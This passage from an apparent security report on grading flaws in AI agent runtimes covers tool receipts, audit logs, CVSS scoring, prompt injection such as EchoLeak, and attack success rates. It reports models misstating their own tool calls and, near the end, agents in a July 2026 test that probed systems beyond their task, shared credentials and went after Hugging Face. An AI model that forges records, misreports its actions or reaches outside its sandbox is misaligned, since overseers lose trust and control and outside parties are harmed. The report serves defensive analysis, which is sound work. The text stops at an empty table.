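All conversations in one running copy of ZeroClaw share a key, so a genuine receipt from one conversation would verify in another. Any check that accepts receipts should therefore also confirm that the receipt belongs to the task in question.

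A missing receipt does not prove that the model invented a call. Receipts from helper agents working in the background do not appear in the reply to the user. According to the documentation, every call gets a receipt, including blocked ones, but a reviewer of singlerider's *feat(agent): HMAC tool execution receipts for hallucination detection* (2026), the code change that introduced the feature, found that the original code created receipts only for successful executions. The version in use may differ, so a grader should block a call and check whether a receipt appears. The change also left receipts off by default, so a grade for a flaw in them has to state that they were switched on.

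### The paper behind the design

ZeroClaw cites Basu (2026), *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, as the basis for its receipts. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an output, but they can take minutes per query, and a correctly run model can still invent a result. Basu's system, NabaOS, instead checks the model's claims against signed receipts. It prompts the model to label each claim as a direct tool result, an inference or another type, and to cite a receipt. It then looks up the receipt and compares details such as counts and names with those in the claim. ZeroClaw's list of shipped features includes creating, logging and displaying receipts, but not checking individual claims against them.

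Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic agent responses in four languages, 1,200 of them with an error inserted. NabaOS caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and it raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Looking up a receipt gives a definite answer, so NabaOS probably missed invented calls when it had to work out which call a sentence referred to. The results are weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers, because the inserted errors imitate the mistakes of an unreliable model. Basu excludes stolen keys and compromised tools from the threats that NabaOS covers.

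Basu writes that changing the result count on a receipt would invalidate its signature, but the formula in the paper covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. Someone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change the count without affecting the signature, and only a comparison with the original output would expose the change. A grader should check which fields the code signs as well as whether the signature is valid.

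### Receipts that outsiders can verify

Public-key signatures remove the need to share the signing key. The runtime signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key without being able to forge one. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format for receipts signed this way for agents' tool calls. Each receipt records whether the policy allowed a call, denied it or held it for approval, and can include a hash of the policy in force. The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It has no standards status and expires in March 2027, so a vendor that follows it can't claim to comply with an IETF standard.

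Each receipt in Farley's format can include a hash of the one before it. If someone removes a receipt from the middle of the chain, the hash in the next one no longer matches the receipt before it. Removing the newest receipt causes no mismatch, so a verifier also needs to know how many receipts to expect. Because the hash is optional, a receipt without one might be the start of a chain or might never have belonged to one.

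A valid signature on a receipt proves only that the signer asserted its contents, not that they are true. For example, a receipt might state that a fund administrator confirmed the right to use some data. Farley's draft accepts that statement as independent evidence only if it has its own valid signature from a key outside the receipt signer's control. The verifier must also get the matching public key from somewhere other than the receipt. In the example assistant, an attacker who controls the orchestrator could sign false receipts under either ZeroClaw's design or Farley's. Public-key signatures would let more people verify who signed the receipts but would not prevent false ones.

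### Four cases that need different grades

The invariant for records requires every tool call and policy decision to leave exactly one accurate record, and every record to match a real event. Reports about false records fall into four cases.

| Case | Does the invariant hold? | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes a false claim, with no receipt | Yes, because the log correctly shows no call | None |
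| A forged receipt passes verification | No | Critical if a decision to let something proceed relies on it; otherwise high |
| A genuine receipt covers a falsified result | Yes, if the receipt records only what the tool returned | Same as a forged receipt if an attacker chose the result and a check should have caught it; otherwise none |
| An attacker deletes a record or prevents it | No | High |

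A false claim without a receipt is an ordinary model error. It may mislead the developer, but the log is still correct and no check has failed. Giving every such claim a security grade would also be unworkable if more than a third of work reports contain one. Falsely denying a tool call is also an ordinary model error. In *GPT-5.5 claims it's trying to call a certain tool*, a developer reports that the model requested one tool, then denied it and blamed the runtime. An accurate log settles such a dispute. Gurram's test runtime discarded tool calls, but it did not log them as having run, so its maintainers should fix the defect as an ordinary bug.

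The grade changes if the runtime treats the model's words as a record. A runtime might copy the model's summary into its log as proof that the tests ran, or allow a merge because the pull request contains the words "tests passed". An approval window might show the model's description of an action instead of the action itself. In each design, the model can write something that only the orchestrator should write, so a false claim counts as a forged record.

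A forged receipt that fails verification is only an attempted attack. If it passes, the grader has to find out why. The software may have skipped verification or accepted a receipt from another task. The forger may also have obtained the signing key, in which case the flaw belongs under secret leakage, with the forged receipts as a consequence. The severity level is the same whatever the cause.

A genuine receipt for a falsified result is harder to grade. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an item to an online shop. The researchers made the network return a forged success message, and the model declared the task finished without checking the order. A receipt for that call could accurately record that the agent sent the request and received a success message. It would be false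 only if it stated that the shop had accepted the return.

The same problem can affect a merge rule. The example assistant runs tests on code that outsiders may have written, and hostile code might make a failing test appear to pass. The receipt would correctly record the output, but untested code would become ready to merge, as in Flaw C. If the rule relies on that output and nothing else checks the code, the level should be the same as for Flaw C because the harm is the same. The runtime's maintainers may not be able to fix this, so the repository's owner may have to run the tests from a copy that outsiders can't change.

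A missing record usually hides an action instead of permitting one, so its severity starts at high, the same level as a forged receipt that no decision relies on. The severity rises to critical if the missing record lets a harmful action proceed. For example, a runtime that finds no record of a payment might pay the invoice again. OWASP lists untraceability among the core risks of AI agents. An agent is untraceable when nobody can reliably work out afterwards what it did and on whose authority. If nobody can cause the loss of a record on purpose, the flaw is a reliability fault, not a vulnerability, though investigators still lack the record.

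A record can also exist without reaching the people who need it. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide from the security training organisation SANS, warns that Copilot's audit entries silently disappear from a company's monitoring if one subscription lapses. When a record is missing, graders should first check whether the service failed to write it or the customer failed to collect it.

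### Whether a forged receipt is critical

Receipt forgery most clearly deserves a critical rating when software uses a receipt to decide what may happen next. A receipt showing that a manager approved a payment then works much like a credential, because anyone who can forge it can have the payment made. A forged receipt for a completed payment may cause the runtime to block a payment that a supplier is still owed. Investigators also rely on records. If a forged entry makes a stolen token look unused, they may leave the token active and reconnect the agent.

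The main argument against giving fabricated receipts the top severity grade is that a false record alone does not give the attacker any data or control. People can often check the record another way, such as by asking the bank whether a payment went through. Forging a receipt also tends to require a key or prior access to the system, and the flaw that provides either one deserves its own grade. Nyx Agent's "high" rating for forged evidence is consistent with this view.

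Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of a receipt. ZeroClaw's documentation describes receipts as a way to detect invented tool calls, not as a replacement for approval. If a forged receipt only led a user to believe a false weather report, a critical rating would be too high. If a company built a payment rule on the same receipts, a forgery that released a payment would be critical for that company. The maintainer can publish the rating as "high by default, critical where a receipt authorises an action", and each customer can check which rating applies to their use.

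### The Copilot audit log

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot tests both arguments. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the customer's audit log. He describes the flaw in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. A user could suppress the log entry, even by accident, with a simple request about how Copilot presented its answer. Korman learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the problem a year earlier.

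This is a missing record that a user can cause on purpose. The attacker might be an employee who plans to join a competitor and wants to read company files without leaving a trace. The employee may be entitled to open the files, but not to keep the access out of the log, so the report passes the triage test. Korman does not report that Copilot opened any file the user had no right to read, although the title of an entry in OECD's database of AI incidents, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), might suggest a leak.

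The proposed scheme rates the flaw high. According to Korman, the only source for the rating, Microsoft rated it "important", the equivalent level on its own scale. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* calls the flaw critical in its headline but quotes Korman on the lower rating, so a grader who relied on the headline would record the wrong severity.

The argument against a critical rating is persuasive here because the missing entry did not let anyone read a new file or take a new action, and the log did not contain a false record that a later check accepted. The argument for critical is stronger for some customers. A hospital, for example, might use the log to decide whether someone has viewed a patient's file and whether it has to report a breach. If it takes a missing entry as proof that nobody looked, it could fail to report a breach, so it could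 reasonably treat the flaw as critical for its own purposes.

The rating also affected what customers learned. Microsoft told Korman that it would not issue a CVE, first because customers did not have to install anything and later because the flaw was "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers, and it scheduled the full fix for 17 August. By contrast, the Copilot flaws of May 2026, which Microsoft labelled critical, received CVEs even though customers had nothing to install.

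Microsoft's rating was reasonable, but the company should have notified customers. Its reasoning works for a flaw whose effects end when the vendor repairs the service. This repair could not restore the missing log entries, so customers who had relied on the log might have needed to reopen old investigations, and they couldn't reassess their records without knowing that entries might be missing.

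## Scoring the same flaws with CVSS

The proposed scheme grades all three sample flaws critical. Under CVSS 3.1, they score 8.6, 9.9 and 6.5, so only Flaw B, the write to the host, is critical.

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns CVSS. It released version 4.0 in November 2023, but many published scores still use 3.1.

### The metrics in version 3.1

A grader answers eight questions, which FIRST calls the base metrics. Each answer except the one on Scope has a numerical constant.

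| Metric | What the grader decides | Answers and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62, or 0.68 if Scope changes; High 0.27, or 0.5 if Scope changes |
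| User Interaction (UI) | Whether a person other than the attacker has to take part | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches something under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker learns | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter or falsify | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
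| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the system from working | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

"Adjacent" covers attacks from the same local network, and "Local" covers attacks through a login or a file on the machine. An impact is High if the loss is total, or if it is partial but has a direct, serious effect. FIRST gives the theft of an administrator's password as an example of a partial but serious loss.

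Some of FIRST's instructions match the proposed scheme. The grader assumes the software is in whatever configuration the attack needs, so a rare configuration doesn't lower the score. The grader also counts only what the attacker gains, so reading a file the attacker could already read adds nothing to the score.

Scope is the CVSS metric closest to a trust boundary. It changes when a flaw in something under one security authority harms something under another. A security authority is a mechanism that controls access, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox.

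### The formula

The grader puts the constants into these equations:

```
ISS            = 1 - (1 - C) × (1 - I) × (1 - A)

Impact         = 6.42 × ISS                                       if Scope is Unchanged
               = 7.52 × (ISS - 0.029) - 3.25 × (ISS - 0.02)^15    if Scope is Changed

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score     = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))             if Unchanged
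               = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))    if Changed
```

ISS is the impact sub-score. If it is zero, the base score is zero. "Roundup" always rounds up to the next tenth, so 8.51 becomes 8.6. Scores of 9.0 or higher are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium and 0.1 to 3.9 low. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gives the same equations in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*.

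Graders write their answers as a string of abbreviations called a vector. For Flaw A, the key sent by email, it begins with `AV:N` and `AC:L`, because the attacker only has to send an email over the internet. The attacker needs no account (`PR:N`) and no action from the developer (`UI:N`). Scope changes (`S:C`) because the key opens an account that the model provider controls. Stealing the key is a serious loss of confidentiality (`C:H`), but the flaw by itself does not alter data (`I:N`) or stop the assistant (`A:N`).

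Flaw B's vector differs from Flaw A's in three answers: `PR:L`, `I:H` and `A:H`. The attacker needs the colleague's low-privileged account, and the harm reaches the laptop outside the sandbox. All three impacts are High because someone who can change files anywhere on the laptop can plant a program that can read, alter or disable almost anything there.

Flaw C, the forged test receipt, has the vector `AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:N/I:H/A:N`. The formatter has low privileges (`PR:L`), and scope is unchanged (`S:U`) if the receipt and the check that accepts it count as parts of one runtime. The only harm is to integrity (`I:H`).

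| Step | Flaw A | Flaw B | Flaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.560 | 0.915 | 0.560 |
| Impact | 3.993 | 6.048 | 3.595 |
| Exploitability | 3.887 | 3.110 | 2.835 |
| Sum, times 1.08 if Scope changes | 8.510 | 9.890 | 6.430 |
| Base score | 8.6 (high) | 9.9 (critical) | 6.5 (medium) |

If the grader considers the forged receipt only a limited loss of integrity, Flaw C's ISS drops to 0.22 and its score to 4.3. That rating is hard to defend when the receipt lets untested code become ready to merge, because a false record with a direct, serious consequence meets FIRST's definition of High.

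### Why the scheme and the score disagree

A flaw that harms only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability can't score above 8.6 in CVSS version 3.1, however easy the attack is. Flaw A scores 8.6. A flaw that lets an attacker steal a credential therefore can't be rated critical if the grader counts only the theft, whether the credential opens a test account or a company's whole cloud.

The proposed scheme counts what a stranger can do with the credential. FIRST allows this only up to a reasonable final outcome that graders are confident the attacker can achieve. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives two examples. In the first, a web server reveals an administrator's password to a remote attacker. The grader counts only the loss of confidentiality, because nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a login prompt. In the second, the attacker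 already has an account on the machine and can log back in as the administrator, so the grader counts all three impacts.

Flaw A is closer to the second example than it first appears, because the model provider's service is on the public internet and a stranger needs only the key to use it. A grader could therefore add a Low integrity impact for whatever the stranger can change in the account, which raises the score to 9.3. The disagreement over Flaw A is mostly about how many of the consequences to count, and it is small. FIRST accepted deviations of up to 0.5 when it fitted the 3.1 formula to its experts' ratings, so a combination the experts considered critical could score 8.6.

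The disagreement over Flaw C is larger. The scheme grades it critical because a later check relies on the receipt, but CVSS has no base metric for whether other controls depend on the falsified data. A grader can get closer to critical by treating the code host, which enforces the merge rule, as a separate security authority. This changes Scope and raises the score to 7.7, which is still high. CVSS scores Flaw C lower because the attacker doesn't learn a secret or take over a machine. A maintainer who starts receipt flaws at high, as the scheme's critics prefer, would be close to the CVSS score.

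Flaw B is critical under both systems, but its CVSS score also depends on whether the grader counts what an attacker could do with the altered files. If the grader counts only the alteration itself, the impact is limited to integrity and the score is 7.7.

### What version 4.0 changes

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) replaces the Scope metric with two sets of impact metrics. The grader rates confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA) and again for any subsequent system the attack harms (SC, SI and SA), so an advisory can show which harm occurred on each side of a boundary. In version 3.1, a grader who set Scope to Changed had to use one set of impact ratings for both sides.

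Attack Complexity now covers only defences that the attacker has to evade. A new metric, Attack Requirements (AT), covers other conditions the attack needs, such as winning a race between two operations. The race in OpenClaw's write flaw, CVE-2026-44112, belongs under AT. Neither metric was designed for language models, so attacks that succeed only sometimes because the model's response varies are still awkward to score.

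In CVSS 4.0, User Interaction can be "None", "Passive" or "Active". "Passive" means the victim does something ordinary, such as opening a website that an attacker has altered. "Active" means the victim takes a specific, conscious step, such as accepting a security prompt.

FIRST also replaced the formula with a lookup table. Its specialists sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared the groups in pairs, and FIRST used those comparisons to rank the groups with the method used to rank chess players. Five members of the CVSS group then marked where they thought critical, high and medium should begin, and FIRST averaged their choices.

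To score a vector, the grader's software finds its group, takes the group's value and subtracts a small amount if the vector is milder than the worst in the group. The file *constants4.py*, part of a scoring library in the Debian operating system, lists the values. Flaw A's vector is `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. It belongs to group 001200, where each digit gives the level of one set of metrics and 0 is the most severe. This group has a value of 8.8.

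The subtraction for Flaw A comes from the impacts on the vulnerable system. The worst vector in the group that matches Flaw A on confidentiality also has a Low impact on integrity and a High impact on availability. Flaw A has neither impact, which puts it three steps below that vector on a scale of eight. The next group down on this scale scores 0.8 lower, so the difference is 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.3. The software averages this with zeros for the three other sets of metrics in which a lower group exists, which gives 0.075. Subtracting this leaves 8.725, which rounds to 8.7. Debian's *cvss4.py* implements this procedure.

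| Flaw | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 | Version 4.0 with a different reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: key sent by email | 8.6 (high) | 8.7 (high) | 9.2 if the provider's account also suffers a High loss of confidentiality |
| B: write to the host | 9.9 (critical) | 9.4 (critical) | 6.5 if the grader records harm only to the host |
| C: forged test receipt | 6.5 (medium) | 7.1 (high) | 5.3 if the loss of integrity is Low; 8.3 if the code host also suffers a High loss |

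The 9.4 for Flaw B assumes High impacts on both the assistant and the laptop. Flaw C rises from medium to high with the same answers as in 3.1. Version 4.0 is also clearer about records. FIRST counts a loss of integrity when someone can deny a critical action because the system didn't log it properly, so missing audit log entries, like those in Microsoft 365 Copilot, can be scored in CVSS. If an employee can suppress an entry through an ordinary account, the score is 5.3 for a Low loss of integrity and 7.1 for a High one.

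### Whether an agent is a user

Graders can score an ordinary web server flaw without asking who the user is. When an email directs an agent's actions, several of the answers needed for a CVSS score become uncertain. The table shows how much Flaw A's CVSS 3.1 score shifts if the grader changes one answer and keeps the rest.

| Changed answer | Reasoning behind it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.6 |
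| User Interaction: Required | Someone had to start the agent or ask it to check mail | 7.4 |
| Privileges Required: Low | The agent acts through a limited account | 7.7 |
| Attack Vector: Local | The agent opens the message as a stored file | 7.1 |
| Scope: Unchanged | The key belongs to the assistant that leaked it | 7.5 |

A grader who changed all four would arrive at 5.0, which is medium.

FIRST defines User Interaction in CVSS 3.1 as the need for "a human user, other than the attacker" to participate. An agent is not human, so a model's decision to follow a hostile instruction shouldn't count as user interaction. But the definition also mentions a "user-initiated process", which describes an agent that a developer has started. The first reading is better because the metric lowers the score when an attacker has to wait for someone to cooperate, and an agent that checks mail every few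 minutes removes that wait.

User Interaction is harder to score when the agent reads mail only at the developer's request. A person has to act, so a strict grader would choose "Required" in CVSS 3.1. Version 4.0 offers "Passive", which fits better because the request is routine and the developer doesn't know it sets off an attack, but choosing it still lowers Flaw A from 8.7 to 7.1. The proposed scheme doesn't lower the grade for ordinary use, which is more realistic for agents because people install an assistant in order to make such requests.

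Approval prompts make the difference larger. Under CVSS 4.0, accepting a prompt counts as Active user interaction even if the prompt described the action falsely, so a leak like Flaw A would score 6.9.

### Whose privileges count

Privileges Required measures the access an attacker has before the attack. An attacker who emails the assistant has no account on it, so the value is None, even if the agent can read the whole mailbox and push code. The agent's access affects the impact metrics, because it determines how much harm the attacker can do. FIRST gives similar guidance for social engineering, where the value is usually None.

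For some attackers, the right value for Privileges Required is less obvious. An outsider might plant an instruction in a comment on a public repository, which requires a free account with the code host. Anyone can create one, so "None" is the sensible value. A colleague who can post in a private channel that the agent reads has access that strangers lack, so "Low" is correct. In Flaw C, the low privileges belong to a tool, the formatter. If the formatter's own code isn't malicious and a colleague with a limited account misuses it, "Low" is still correct. If an outsider has published a malicious version of the formatter, the outsider needed no account, and the CVSS 3.1 score rises from 6.5 to 7.5.

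Attack Vector raises a related problem. The FIRST guide classes a flaw in a document reader as Local even if the document arrived by email, because the reader doesn't depend on the network. It classes a flaw as Network if the vulnerable program itself receives the hostile data over the network. The example assistant fetches mail itself, so Network is right for Flaw A. A coding agent that reads a hostile file from a folder on the laptop looks more like the document reader. But the two attacks can work the same way, and the coding agent may then send data over the network. The guide also uses Network when an attack needs a connection to carry the stolen data out, which gives the grader a reason to choose Network for both.

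### Which component is the vulnerable system

An injected email passes through a mail connector, a model and an orchestrator before it reaches a tool, and different companies may have written these parts. FIRST tells graders to choose the vulnerable system by looking for a set of software with one coherent function and set of security policies. Anything that serves only that system counts as part of it, such as a database that only a smart speaker uses, which is FIRST's example.

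By this rule, the example assistant's orchestrator, container and secret store form one system because nothing else uses them. The laptop, the code host and the model provider are separate systems. This division is much coarser than the nine trust zones. A token that moves from the secret store into the model's context crosses a boundary on the map but stays inside one CVSS system, at least until the runtime sends the context to the provider.

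How a grader divides the harm between the vulnerable system and subsequent systems can change a score more than the harm itself does. Suppose a grader scores Flaw B in CVSS 4.0 and records total loss on the laptop but no harm to the assistant, because the flaw only affects things outside the sandbox. A complete takeover of the host then scores 6.5, or medium. If the grader also records total loss for the assistant, the score is 9.4, because the lookup table gives much more weight to the vulnerable system than to subsequent ones.

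The second answer is correct here, because the orchestrator runs on the laptop and anyone who controls the laptop also controls the assistant. One of FIRST's examples supports this answer: if an attacker in a virtual machine can read or delete the host's files, possibly including the virtual machine's own, the guide counts harm to both systems. A grader who scores a sandbox escape in CVSS 4.0 should check whether control of the host also gives control of the assistant before publishing a medium rating.

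### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot by injecting instructions. It has two published CVSS 3.1 scores. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a vulnerability database entry, records Microsoft's score of 9.3, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists NVD's score of 7.5.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector, Attack Complexity | Network, Low | Network, Low |
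| Privileges Required, User Interaction | None, None | None, None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) |

The two scorers agree on how an attacker would exploit the flaw and on how much information was at risk. If NVD changed only its Scope rating, its score would rise to 8.6. The other scorer's Low rating for integrity impact accounts for the remaining 0.7 of the difference.

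The Scope value depends on whether Copilot and the mail and files it searches count as one system. Microsoft runs all of them, and Copilot works with the user's own permissions, which supports NVD's value. But the mail and file services are separate from Copilot and work without it, which supports Microsoft's. Microsoft's integrity value is harder to justify from the public description, which mentions only disclosure. Without the integrity impact, Microsoft's vector would be identical to Flaw A's.

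Microsoft and NVD both answered "None" for User Interaction. But according to a social media post that Intruder quotes, the hostile email sat unread until someone asked Copilot a routine question. On a strict reading of CVSS 3.1, that makes the answer "Required", which would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. Their choice is consistent with the view that ordinary use of an assistant shouldn't reduce a grade, but another scorer could follow the written definition and get a lower score.

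STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) gives CVE-2025-53787, a later Copilot leak, a score of 7.5 and a vector with no integrity impact, but the same page lists the integrity impact as Low. Under the CVSS formula, the score matches the vector, because a Low integrity impact would have produced 8.2. The vector also leaves Scope unchanged, as NVD did for EchoLeak. If Scope had been marked as changed, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak, the score would have been 8.6.

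### The Semantic Kernel file write

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's software kit for building agents. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* describes a flaw in the kit's .NET version that allowed files to be written to arbitrary locations through a plugin for running Python sessions. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 1.71.0. Developers who couldn't update could add a filter that checks the file path in each call against a list of permitted paths. The filter is a boundary after the model because it works whatever call the model generates.

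vuln.today's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) gives the vector from GitHub's advisory, which is the same as Flaw B's and also scores 9.9. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25592* lists the flaw at 10. Every answer in GitHub's vector except Privileges Required is already the most severe one available. Changing it from Low to None raises the score to 10, so this is the likely source of the difference, unless Averlon rounded up.

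Either answer could be right, depending on who can get text to the agent. An attacker needs an account if only a company's logged-in staff can talk to the agent, but not if it also reads mail from strangers. Microsoft can't know which kind of agent its customers will build. Under the FIRST guide, graders should score a library for the reasonable worst case and explain their assumptions. Each product that uses the library then needs its own score, which is zero if the product never calls the faulty function. The worst case for an agent kit is probably an agent that reads text from strangers, so "None" and a score of 10 follow the guide more closely.

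The same flaw can also score differently in different builds of a product. Red Hat, which distributes open-source software, says its scores can differ from NVD's because a flaw's effect depends on how a vendor compiles and configures the product, while NVD publishes one score for all builds. That can't explain the two EchoLeak scores, since Copilot is a single service that only Microsoft runs.

The impact ratings behind the 9.9 score are less certain than they look. GitHub rated the confidentiality loss from Semantic Kernel's write flaw as High, whereas VulnCheck recorded none for OpenClaw's similar flaw. GitHub must have counted what an attacker could do after the write.

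CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, assesses flaws with a shorter set of questions than CVSS uses. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592*, CISA judged the technical impact of the Semantic Kernel flaw "total" but did not consider the attack automatable. The Genevois Informatique entry for EchoLeak shows that CISA judged its impact "partial" and the attack automatable. EchoLeak was easier to use against many targets at once, while the Semantic Kernel flaw gave an attacker more control over each one, a difference that customers can't see from the CVSS scores of 9.3 and 9.9.

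### What a CVSS score is good for

CVSS has advantages that a rubric based on one runtime's zones and invariants lacks. Its definitions are public, and FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so readers can reproduce the number and see where two scorers differ, as with EchoLeak. Customers can also compare flaws in an agent runtime, a browser and a router without learning three vendors' meanings of "critical".

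NIST (2022), the US standards agency, points out that no ground truth for severity has been available, so CVSS's maintainers base its equations on their own expert opinion. The proposed scheme also lacks a ground truth, and it rests on fewer opinions. Published scores vary with the grader, even though the calculation is reproducible.

According to FIRST's guide, a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Customers can add Threat metrics, which reflect whether attackers are using a flaw, and Environmental metrics, which reflect the customer's own systems. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes how to do this in stages. Customers have to score these added metrics themselves because NVD scores only the base metrics.

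Environmental metrics can reduce the disagreement between CVSS and the proposed scheme. In version 3.1, a customer can declare that a loss of confidentiality or integrity would be catastrophic for it. Declaring this for confidentiality raises Flaw A's score from 8.6 to 10, and declaring it for integrity raises Flaw C's from 6.5 to 8.3. Version 4.0 already assumes the highest requirement unless the customer lowers it, so a customer can't raise either flaw's score this way. FIRST also permits extensions that add metrics without changing the existing ones, and OWASP's AIVSS adjusts a CVSS score for properties of the agent.

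FIRST lets a maintainer publish separate base scores for different versions or platforms, as long as each comes with a full vector. A maintainer who publishes only one score has to use the highest. For a chain of flaws, the grader can combine the easiest starting conditions with the worst outcome and list the individual scores beside the result. Both practices fit the scheme's rules for configurations and chains.

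A maintainer can therefore publish both grades and explain any difference between them. An advisory for Flaw C might read "critical where a receipt authorises a merge; CVSS 3.1 base score 6.5, which does not reflect that use of receipts", followed by the vector. Without the explanation, a customer that patches only flaws scoring 7.0 or more would skip the update, even if its merge rule accepts the forged receipts.

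## Grading harm that passes through a model's decision

Prompt injection doesn't work every time, but CVSS and the severity table both grade an attack as if it works whenever its conditions are met. The same hostile email may fail against an agent 49 times and succeed on the fiftieth, because the model's output varies from run to run. A model may also take a harmful step during an ordinary task, with no attacker involved. In both cases, the harm comes from a model-mediated action, which occurs only because of a model's decision.

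### Attacks that work some of the time

Suppose a hostile email succeeds with probability p each time an agent reads it. It fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

```
P(at least one success) = 1 - (1 - p)^n
```

If p is 2%, a single email will almost certainly fail. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and it passes 50% at the 35th attempt. If p is cut to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 2,000 attempts to reach the same 87%.

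Recently measured attack success rates vary widely. Gray Swan's figures for Claude Fable 5.1 were 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. Assuming independent attempts, the formula predicts about 1.5% within fifteen, or anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2% because the 0.1% is rounded. The result is therefore compatible with independence but doesn't establish it. For the strongest rival model, the rate was 9.2% within fifteen attempts. If those attempts were independent, each had about a 0.6% chance of success, and 100 attempts would have about a 47% chance of at least one success. Rates also depend on the kind of attack. Multi-step attacks on OpenClaw's workspace files succeeded 95.5% of the time.

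Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 2% of installations have a setting that makes the email work every time, and the other 98% are immune. The average success rate is still 2%. An attacker who sends one email to each of 100 random installations has the 87% chance that the formula gives, but one who sends 100 emails to a single installation has only a 2% chance. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the email will do better than the formula predicts, while one whose address the mail provider blocks after the third try will do worse. One attempt can also make others more likely to succeed, as in the OpenAI incident described below, where agents posted working credentials for other agents to use.

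The most useful figure is therefore a measured rate of how often an attacker who adapts succeeds against one target within a stated number of attempts. The formula is a substitute when nobody has measured that rate.

### Whether a model's resistance should lower the grade

A success rate depends on the model as well as the runtime, so it can change while the runtime stays the same. The proposed scheme therefore leaves the success rate, p, out of the severity level. To test an invariant without the model, a grader can replace the model with a short script that proposes the harmful tool call every time. If the runtime carries out the call, the grader sets the level from the effect. If the runtime blocks the call, it would also block the same call from a persuaded model. The reporter still has to show that hostile text, or the model's own mistake, could lead to that call in a real installation.

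The rate can then appear beside the grade, with the model version, the date, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. A rate of zero needs the same details. If 300 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row.

A model's resistance to an attack is a reason to adjust the flaw's repair priority rather than its severity. Maintainers have a fair argument for lowering the severity, since a flaw that works half the time will harm more customers than one that works once in a thousand tries, and a customer who sees "critical" on both may fix the wrong one first. But adjusting the priority addresses that concern. Lowering the severity would tie the grade to something the maintainer often doesn't control, because customers can switch to a cheaper model and providers can update a model without changing its name.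 OWASP's AIVSS, by contrast, includes an agent's non-determinism as a factor in its score.

OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident shows how much a model's rate of harmful actions can vary. During part of one research model's training, the model increasingly probed systems outside its task and was sometimes rewarded for it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the production software and instructions instead of the lighter ones used for research. If severity depended on this rate, editing the instructions could change a flaw's grade even if the flaw stayed the same.

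OpenAI also tried a second model that reviews risky tool calls before they run. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. Such a reviewer is worth having, but it is defence in depth, so it doesn't lower the severity grade of the underlying flaw.

### From a test environment into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. The test, ExploitGym, ran in isolated environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Agents could install software through JFrog's Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

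The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and the agents began to look for answers elsewhere. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the solutions, though nobody had told them to attack it.

This environment needs a different map from the example assistant's because each agent's sandbox is a separate zone, the package server is another, and Hugging Face has its own production systems and secret store. The grader can still use the severity table by applying it to the effect of each boundary crossing.

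| Date | What happened | Invariant broken | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
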